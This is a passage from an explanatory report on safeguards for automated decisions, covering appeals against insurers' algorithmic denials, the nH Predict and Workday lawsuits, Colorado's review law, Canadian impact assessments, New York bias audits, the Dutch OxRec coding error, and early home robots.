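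No published field trial seems to measure whether people who receive better explanations win more appeals. Many people never ask for an explanation. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that in a survey for the Dutch regulator, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. An explanation given only on request doesn't help them. The American rule is better in this respect, because the lender must either send the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A European bank could likewise put the reasons, the data behind them and how to challenge them in the refusal letter.

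## Challenging a decision and getting it corrected

A refusal letter that mentions the missed payment gives the loan applicant something to dispute, but she still has to get somebody to reconsider the loan. Most appeals follow similar steps, whether they concern credit, benefits or medical care, and people can give up at every step. Some of the best figures on how few people appeal come from American health insurance. About 33 million people get Medicare through private plans called Medicare Advantage. Nearly all of them need the insurer's approval before some kinds of expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing home, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of insurers' reports to the government.

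### The steps of an appeal

Suppose a man of 80 has broken his hip. The hospital asks his health plan to approve three weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home, and the plan refuses because its software predicts he will manage at home. The refusal takes effect at once, so unless he or his family can pay, he goes without the rehabilitation during the appeal.

A patient who is refused care has to learn of the decision and realise that he can challenge it. If the letter says only that the care isn't medically necessary, he may assume that a doctor studied his case and not challenge the refusal. If he is in pain, he may not read the letter closely. A rejected job applicant can be worse off, because an employer whose software screens her out may never write to her.

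To know what to argue, he needs the file, which shows the information the plan used about him. Getting it takes time, and the plan may refuse to explain how the software works, on the grounds that it's a trade secret. Suppose the file records that he can climb stairs, although his physiotherapist wrote that he can't. He can easily prove an error like this with the physiotherapist's note. But correcting the record doesn't change the outcome unless somebody also reruns the software or reviews the case. Likewise, the loan applicant may have to apply again even if the credit agency deletes the missed payment from her record.

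Medicare's rules then require the plan to have a different person reconsider the decision, and that person must be a doctor if the dispute is about medical need. The plan has 72 hours in urgent cases and otherwise up to 30 days for care the patient hasn't yet had. The patient usually depends on his own doctor for evidence, and a busy practice may decide that three weeks of rehabilitation don't justify the paperwork.

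If the plan upholds its refusal, it must send the case to an outside reviewer. The patient doesn't have to file anything, so no one misses this review by failing to request it. Other appeal systems could copy this. Appealing further, to a judge, requires a new request and can take months, and by then the patient will have recovered without the care or got worse.

If he wins the appeal, he gets the care, or a refund if he already paid for it. If he couldn't pay and fell at home, there is no bill to refund, and he would have to sue for compensation. A successful appeal may therefore do the least for the people most harmed by a wrongful refusal.

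Modest losses at each step add up. If one person in five gives up at each of five steps, only a third finish.

### A hearing before the payments stop

New York officials used to stop a family's welfare payments after an internal review and hold a full hearing only later. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process and that the agency had to hold a hearing before it cut anyone off. The agency also had to give recipients its reasons in good time and let them speak in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to be impartial and rely only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing.

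Such a pause can be expensive. Suppose an agency plans to stop payments of $500 a month to 1,000 people, 100 of whom are entitled to them, and hearings take two months. Paying everyone in the meantime would give $900,000 to people who aren't entitled to it, and the agency may never recover much of that. Stopping at once would deprive the 100 entitled people of a total of $100,000. The court gave more weight to what the money means to someone with no other income, who may be unable to buy food or prepare a case while she waits. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, warned that an agency that can't easily stop payments will take longer to approve them, which would leave new applicants, who are just as poor, without payments while they wait.

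Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, how far extra procedures would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. An agency that uses software can measure the risk of a mistake. In the earlier fraud example, 85% of the flags were for honest people, which is a strong argument for a hearing before payments stop.

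The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so Goldberg doesn't help the loan applicant against a private bank. Goldberg also protects payments that people already receive, whereas pausing a refusal would mean giving the applicant the loan, or the man with the broken hip his three weeks of care, before anyone had decided whether they should have it. As a compromise, Medicare Advantage lets patients already in a nursing home get a fast outside review when a plan ends their cover, but the plan can stop paying on the date in its notice. A patient who stays and then loses the review has to pay for the extra days.

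### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that a flawed algorithm called nH Predict had replaced doctors' judgment. Payerchin reports in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states.

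The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care they will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from Wendell Potter's newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes the allegations and the case's progress. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. According to the complaint, patients who appealed got about 90% of these denials overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and the company knew this.

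Potter also reports that staff were given a 2023 target, in internal documents, of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, although the target may have applied to an average over many patients. If the report is right, these employees had little real authority to depart from the software's predictions. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

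No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge let the plaintiffs continue with their breach of contract claims, which argue that UnitedHealth broke its promises about how it would make coverage decisions. The judge held that federal Medicare law didn't block those claims. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying the developer, naviHealth. By late September the case was moving towards a decision on whether it could proceed as a class action. Humana, another large insurer that used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

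### Why most wrongful denials stand

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 10,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, 800 people get their denials reversed and 9,200 do not. The insurer could still truthfully say that patients win four out of five appeals.

In general, if a is the share of wrongly denied people who appeal and s is the share of their appeals that succeed, the share of wrongful denials left standing is

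1 − a × s

The table applies this to several combinations. The last row uses the figures alleged in the nH Predict complaint and assumes every denial was wrong.

| Share who appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | Denials reversed | Denials that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 800 | 9,200 |
| 10% | 100% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 1,600 | 8,400 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 18 | 9,982 |

Doubling the number of people who appeal would correct wrong decisions for 800 more people, while replacing reviewers who get 80% of appeals right with perfect reviewers would do so for only 200 more. An insurer or agency that wants to correct its mistakes should therefore work on making appeals easier before making them more accurate.

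The real figures for Medicare Advantage are close to the first row. KFF found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of all requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials. Some of the other 3.7 million denials were certainly correct, but nobody knows how many. The share of denials appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, though it barely changed between 2023 and 2024.

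### What reversed appeals say about error rates

An 80% reversal rate on appeal can overstate the share of all denials that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose a plan denies 100,000 requests, 10,000 of them wrongly. Of the 10,000 wrongly denied, 1,000 appeal and 800 win. Of the 90,000 rightly denied, 250 appeal and all lose. The plan then reverses 800 of 1,250 appealed denials, or 64%, although only 10% of all its denials were wrong.

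If those denials were 7.7% of all requests, the plan handled about 1.3 million requests, and less than 1% of its decisions were wrongful denials. Wrongful approvals wouldn't show up in the appeals, because people don't appeal when their request is approved.

The reversal rate can also understate how often denials are wrong, because some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal and the insurer's reviewers may defer to its first decision. But KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document, so the denial was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

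The "90% error rate" that social media posts attribute to nH Predict is misleading because it covers only denials that patients appealed. If 20 of every 10,000 denied patients appealed and 18 won, we would know nothing about the other 9,980. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found a similarly high reversal rate for nursing-home stays, where plans overturned 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had processed. Such high rates are a good reason to examine the unappealed denials, but they don't show how many of those were wrong.

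In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, patients or providers appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of the appeals. The higher success rate for equipment could mean that only people with very strong cases appealed or that those denials were worse, and the appeal figures can't show which.

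### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Incentives are harder to get right in WISeR, Medicare's six-state pilot of advance approval, because its contractors earn a percentage of the savings. The agency that runs Medicare says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026).

Suppose a contractor earns $100 for each treatment it prevents and loses the payment whenever an appeal succeeds. It would still earn $920,000 on the 10,000 wrongful denials in the example. A penalty for a high appeal rate could help, but the contractor could lower that rate by making appeals more tedious instead of making fewer mistakes. A penalty based on mistakes found in a random sample of denials would be harder to avoid.

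Use of the targeted services has fallen. Health researchers Neprash and Barnett compared the pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Relative to the other states, use of epidural steroid injections, which treat back pain, fell by 15.0% in the first six months, and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Use of services that didn't need approval didn't change significantly, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the new requirement probably caused the declines.

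Neprash says nobody can yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the spending was suspicious. The average payment for skin substitutes, which doctors use on severe wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. But a fall in use also includes patients who gave up on getting care, and they may have no denial to appeal.

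For years, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours each way for a quarterly spinal injection. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that this year he made one trip and learned that he needed approval, then made another to get the injection. His clinic then asked him to come back to fill out a form about how he felt, but he didn't go.

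Patients who challenge a denial can wait a long time. In Arizona, doctors spent more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange a conversation with a reviewer, then waited weeks for it, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. In Texas, officials estimated that contractors approved only 62% of requests on the first try. A doctor may skip advance approval, but the same contractor can then refuse payment after treatment and leave the patient with the bill.

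To address some of these problems, the agency ordered Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, to submit a plan for correcting missed deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. One patient there said it took more than two months to overturn an incorrect denial. Unlike an individual appeal, pressure from the agency can speed up every case in a state.

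### Colorado's right to correction and review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets out the steps for appealing decisions made from 1 January 2027 in which software materially influenced the result. A bank that refuses the loan applicant must tell her within 30 days what it decided, what part the software played and how to use her rights. She can ask which types of data the software used and where they came from. The bank must then tell her how to correct wrong data and, if she asks, give her a "meaningful human review".

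The act defines that review more strictly than most laws do. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not "default to the system output". In the loan applicant's case, that should mean the reviewer looks at the disputed payment as well as the score.

These rights have two gaps. The act lets her correct facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores", so getting the missed payment deleted won't necessarily change the 12% the bank calculated from it. Only a review can do that, and the bank must offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bank would earn €100 on her loan, so if an hour of a loan officer's time costs €50, it could argue that an hour's review isn't reasonable. An error in a small loan or a cheap insurance policy could then go uncorrected because little money is at stake, even if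 the same error affects thousands of people.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted rules in November 2026 that include conditions for declining a review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. An earlier draft, from August, gave companies 45 days to complete a review, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). Including the 30 days allowed for the notice, an applicant could wait 75 days for an answer even if she requested a review immediately.

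The act doesn't suspend the decision in the meantime. Under the October draft, a company would have had to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrected the data (changes summarised in National Law Review, *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026). Such a pause would help someone whose lender was about to start collecting a debt more than it would help someone refused a new loan.

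Many of the people in this section couldn't use the Colorado law. It largely exempts health insurers and hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law, so the man with the broken hip gets no review under it. The Colorado law lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the Department of Law says it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

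An applicant also can't sue under the act if the bank ignores her. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take less than half of one employee's time. The AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the state can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on the company's motion.

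### Remedies that don't depend on each person

When an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the deployer can search its records for everyone affected by that rule and decide their cases again. Suppose there are 10,000 wrongful denials and 8% are corrected through individual appeals, leaving 9,200. If one rule caused 6,000 of the denials, a single successful appeal followed by a search could correct all 6,000. If separate mistakes caused the other 4,000 and 8% of those were corrected through individual appeals, 3,680 would remain.

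This works only when the cases share a cause. It would help people refused because of a bad threshold or proxy, but not the loan applicant, whose problem is a single wrong entry in their file. The deployer also has a reason to treat every reversal as an isolated mistake, as the Australian government did when tribunals ruled against Robodebt. An outside reviewer should therefore have the power to order the search.

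The United States has reopened past decisions made by people on a large scale. In Sullivan v. Zebley (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had used too strict a test for children's disability benefits. The settlement that followed offered new decisions to several hundred thousand children whom officials had refused over the previous decade. More than 100,000 of them got benefits, some after waiting ten years.

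Collective lawsuits can win compensation as well as a new decision, and they give lawyers access to documents that no single patient could obtain, like those the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce. But they are slow, as they were for Robodebt's claimants. Almost three years after filing, the nH Predict plaintiffs still didn't know whether they could sue as a class. An insurer can also object that one trial can't settle thousands of cases because every patient's medical needs are different. The contract claim may help the plaintiffs answer that objection, because it concerns how UnitedHealth promised to make decisions, which doesn't depend on any one patient's injuries.

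Pausing a decision prevents harm that the other remedies can only repair, and an automatic pause also protects people who wouldn't have known to ask for one. Pauses suit debts and the ending of benefits best. A short pause might also work for a refusal of urgent care, with the plan paying for the nursing home until an outside reviewer answered. If the reviewer had 72 hours and a bed cost $400 a day, the plan would risk $1,200, and the man with the broken hip would not have to wait at home.

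## Testing, records and liability for organisations

People can appeal only after a decision has harmed them. Deployers can look for faults earlier by studying a system before launch, testing its results and keeping records that outsiders can check. The prospect of a fine or a lawsuit gives them a reason to do this.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's federal departments have had to assess their decision software since April 2019. The employment and transport departments and the federal police are among those that have done so, according to *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rule covers software that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests, so a department can't avoid it by having an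 official sign each decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to publish the results before using a system and to update them when its functions change.

The assessment is a questionnaire called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The May 2026 version includes 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for possible effects on people, 8 for the type of decision, and 54 for the project, system and algorithm. The percentage of points scored determines the system's level, and higher levels have stricter requirements.

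| Level | Share of the 169 points | Peer review | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

At every level, the department must consult its lawyers before development starts, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions.

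Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, data checks and audit trails. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a benefits agency scores 92 risk points for fraud-detection software, or 54%, which is Level III. With 61 safeguard points, it gets no deduction. One more point, which a favourable answer about record-keeping could provide, would lower its risk score to 78.2, or 46%, and move the software to Level II, where an official no longer has to make the final decision.

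The weights are also debatable. A department that gave the most serious answer to every question about the decision and its effects on people would score only 60 points, or 36%. Unless the data or the technology added more points, a system that could ruin people's lives would be at Level II. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This rewards ignorance on the risk questions, because a department that has never asked where its data came from can score lower than one that has asked and found a problem.

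Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, a weakness that World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* finds in similar tools from other countries. Peer review starts only at Level II, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), so a department that underestimates the risk can also avoid the review most likely to correct the mistake. In one published example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that helps prioritise employment insurance files scored 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire, which placed it at Level I. That level may well be right, but it meant the system needed no peer review and no notice to claimants.

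### The European version

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment for many high-risk systems from December 2027. The requirement applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. The bank in the loan example would have to carry out an assessment. A private employer that screens job applicants normally would not, although the Act also classes hiring software as high-risk.

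The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it could affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the regulator.

Article 27 has no scores or levels, so a deployer can't reduce its duties by improving its score, and a worrying answer doesn't automatically trigger a stricter duty. The assessment's effect therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator reads it. Public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database, but the part covering policing and migration is closed to the public. The bank doesn't have to publish anything, so a refused applicant would probably never see the assessment.

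### New York's bias audits

A bias audit measures what the software does, whereas an impact assessment mostly records what a deployer expects to happen. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a bias audit for certain hiring and promotion tools. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, an employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

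The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women for interview, the ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

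A ratio of 0.67 would fail the 80% rule that American employment regulators use. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. A rejected woman would have to bring a claim under another law, and the published ratio might help her.

A ratio near 1 can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a tool passes 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.95, but the tool rejects women twice as often as men. The ratio is also unstable in small groups. If an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 2 of 10 women, selecting one more woman raises the ratio from 0.67 to 1. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

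### How employers avoided the law

Local Law 144 applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. The law therefore covers an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and work history 30% each, but not one that weights all three equally, even though the score still decides many close cases. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and they have a good reason to decide that it doesn't, because publishing a poor ratio could invite a lawsuit.

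For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 of the required notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their use fell outside the definition. Neither the researchers nor job applicants had any way to tell these employers apart from those that ignored the law.

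New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with Local Law 144, its law on hiring software. DLA Piper reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's help line about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also describes little effort to enforce the law without a complaint. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking some employers to demonstrate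 their tools.

A broader definition would remove the easiest way for employers to avoid the law. New York could require every employer that uses a score to publish either an audit or a signed statement explaining why the law doesn't apply. Investigators could then check the statements.

### An inspection of OxRec

Three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. Since 2018 they had used OxRec, a formula that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within two years and labels it low, medium or high. In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the OxRec software's code and version history. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, found that the software had never worked correctly.

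OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else, and the programmers had swapped them. The software therefore overestimated the risk for people who had not been in prison and underestimated it for prisoners. It also used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems in the general score instead of the published 0.571.

The inspectors ran the possible combinations of answers through both the faulty software and a version that worked as the developers intended. For reoffending of any kind, the faulty software put 21% of the combinations in the wrong risk category, 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, it put about 6% in the wrong category. Some combinations are more common than others, so the share of people placed in the wrong category may have been different.

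Even with the code fixed, the formula would still be based on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. Probation staff applied it to Dutch suspects, some of whom had never been to prison. The Dutch version also defined 11 of the formula's 13 facts differently, for example by counting volunteering as work. The formula's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people by risk, fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands.

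The original formula also used migration background. The Dutch version avoided this by giving everyone 30.75% of the points an immigrant would have received, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were immigrants. This may produce a sensible average for a group, but it gives every individual a number the original model would not have given them. The Dutch version still used income and a neighbourhood score, which can act as proxies for migration background. In 2020, law professor Gijs van Dijck warned of possible ethnic profiling, and members of parliament questioned the minister, Dekker (2020). The probation organisations judged that there was no discrimination and did not try to measure it.

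Staff could depart from the score if they gave reasons, but an internal podcast told them that their judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. They would have had trouble noticing the fault anyway, since a risk of 34% looks as plausible as one of 39%. The formula was public and fairly simple, but that didn't help because the mistake was in the code. Somebody could probably have found the swap in an afternoon by comparing a few hand-calculated cases with the software's results.

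The probation organisations paused OxRec on 12 February 2026 and now have colleagues check one another's advice. They plan to bring OxRec back after repairs, according to the government's reply, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The ministry regrets the errors but says it can't establish whether they changed any advice or sentence, because nobody can reconstruct the human judgment behind each piece of advice.

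### Logs, monitoring and registers

With better records, the ministry could have answered much of that question. Probation officers were supposed to form their own view first and use OxRec at the end as a "mirror". If the software had required them to record that view before showing the score, the ministry could now count how often they changed their minds after seeing it.

A useful log for a loan decision would contain the facts the software used and their sources, the version of the model, the score, the threshold, and anything a reviewer changed. The bank could then rerun the woman's application without the missed payment, and find everyone a faulty version had scored. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That is short for a fault like OxRec's, which lasted seven years. Keeping logs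 longer means holding more personal data, but deployers need those records to reopen old decisions.

Monitoring compares the software's predictions with what later happens. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 people whose average predicted risk of default is 6%. It should expect about 60 defaults, though the number would usually vary by chance between 45 and 75. If 90 people default, the predicted risks have probably become too low, perhaps because the economy has changed.

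The bank learns nothing in this way about the people it refused. It could approve a few of them at random to get at least a rough check on whether these applicants are as risky as the model predicts. In the earlier example, it expects to lose €20 on a loan to someone with a 12% risk, so 100 such loans would cost it about €2,000.

Public registers let outsiders see which systems exist. The Netherlands has a national one, but OxRec was not in it when the inspectorate investigated. The ministry says that its organisations have listed their high-risk AI systems and other influential algorithms there since the end of 2025. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' tools, which this year contained a record number. State auditors have criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own systems, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI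 governance* (2026). A register can help a journalist or lawyer work out what to ask about, but it would not have revealed OxRec's swapped formulas.

### Do audits become paperwork?

Some evidence supports the complaint that assessments and audits produce documents instead of better decisions. Canadian departments grade themselves, and New York's officials missed most of the problems in the audits they read. The Dutch probation organisations had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for OxRec. Doing so might not have revealed the fault, because they could have completed the assessment without anyone running the code.

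The Comptroller and the Dutch inspectorate found problems by going back to the original material. In New York, this was possible because the law had forced companies to publish something. Even an audit that is worthless when it appears may become useful later if it contains enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Regulators should therefore ask for the number of people in each group as well as the ratios, and for test cases with known correct answers. They should also redo a random sample of assessments each year, including those that put a system at the lowest level.

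These inspections need legal powers, and the law may not cover older or simpler tools. The Dutch inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system, but the AI Act would not apply to it until 2030. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec to examine where the Act draws the line between traditional statistics and AI. People whom a formula misjudges have the same interest in having it checked whether or not the Act counts it as AI.

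### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used screening software from Workday. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

Workday wasn't going to employ Mobley, but the federal laws that ban employers from discriminating by race, age or disability define an employer to include its "agent". In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She reasoned that the software, as he described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims concern disparate impact,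 meaning that a neutral-looking practice excludes one group much more than another.

In the common law of agency, an agent acts for another party, with both sides' consent and under that party's control. Control is the hard part to establish, because an employer can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it, and that employers can reconfigure the tools, overrule them or end the contract. This is persuasive, but customers have similar powers over almost any software they buy, so the limit on who counts as an agent has to come from what the employer delegated. Chang also draws the limit there, so a company that only stores applications in a database would not be an agent.

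Workday denies discriminating. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, the company says that its tools consider only job qualifications and that customers "maintain full control" of hiring. The claim about customer control partly works against Workday, since an agent is someone under another's control. It helps Workday more on whether the software took any part in the decisions. Evidence of employers' settings, and of how often recruiters advanced someone whom the software ranked low, would help to answer that question. The EU court faced a similar question in SCHUFA and placed the duty on the company that calculated the score.

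In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action against Workday over age discrimination. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. People have to sign up to join, and just over 15,000 have, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. The applicants have since asked the court to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of people. Their main argument, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, is that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether that design discriminates.

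On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse, arguing that the applicants can't show that the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). It also wants her to undo the age collective. Boursorama reports Workday's claim that most customers never used the feature that compares the skills on a CV with those in the job advertisement, one of three features in dispute. If employers used the software in very different ways, the single answer the applicants want may not exist. Judge Lin plans to hear the question in March.

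Workday argues that federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. If Workday wins that argument, the collective action over age claims would end, though other claims could continue. In June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims under California law even for applicants from other states, because the applicants allege that Workday designed and ran the software from California, according to Duane Morris. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

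### Who may sue

Most people whom an automated decision harms depend on one of three kinds of enforcement.

| Kind of enforcement | Example | Who can act | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's fine | Uber, fined under the GDPR | The regulator | The state |
| Private lawsuit | Mobley v. Workday | The applicants | The applicants, if they win |
| Law with no individual right to sue | Colorado's SB 26-189 | The attorney general | The state |

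A regulator can demand documents and punish a practice that harmed each person too little to justify a lawsuit. The fines it imposes don't compensate anyone, although the GDPR separately lets people claim for their losses. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but gives them no right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

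A fine deters a deployer only if the deployer sees a real chance of being caught. New York City can charge up to $1,500 a day for each violation of Local Law 144, or $547,500 a year. Suppose a bias audit costs $20,000. An employer that cared only about money would pay for one if it thought the chance of a full year's penalty was above 3.7%. After the city found one problem in 32 reviews, many employers could reasonably have thought the chance was lower. Finding more violations would help more than raising the fine, because the city can fine employers only for violations it finds.

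Laws that only officials can enforce also depend on who is in office. In January 2025 the American employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and that April an executive order required federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Mobley's lawsuit continued because he didn't need an agency to bring it. If only officials could enforce the federal laws, as is the case with Colorado's act, his lawsuit might have ended.

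Private lawsuits also have gaps, partly because applicants often don't know that software screened them. Experts cited by Boursorama think this may explain why there have been so few cases. Applicants who do know need data that only the developer and the employers hold. Businesses object that the right to sue encourages weak claims, which a company may settle because a trial costs more. A legislature could partly address this objection by letting a company defend itself with a recent, independent audit that found no significant disparity. The company would then have a reason to commission a thorough audit, since the applicants' lawyers would examine it closely.

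## How the safeguards carry over to robots

Reviews, explanations and appeals are designed for decisions that take some time to have lasting effects. A bank can still grant a loan a month after refusing it. A robot's decision may be a movement that nobody can undo, although some of its decisions take effect slowly, like those in the earlier examples.

### What robots could do in 2026

NEO is a home robot from 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X's California factory is now in production, and the company plans to deliver to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. NEO should be able to open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day, The Robot Report says. For chores it doesn't know, the owner can book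 a 1X employee to steer it remotely with a virtual-reality headset.

It is unclear how much 1X's robot NEO can do alone. 1X says in a press release that NEO can "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios". But when The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing it in October 2025, a person steered it throughout, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even with a person in control, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher (SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*). That test is a year old, and 1X's chief executive has since promised that NEO will do most chores alone in 2026, though not very well at first. Notebookcheck notes that the company had not said which chores. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, also tells customers to expect remote operation for most tasks, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion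 Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

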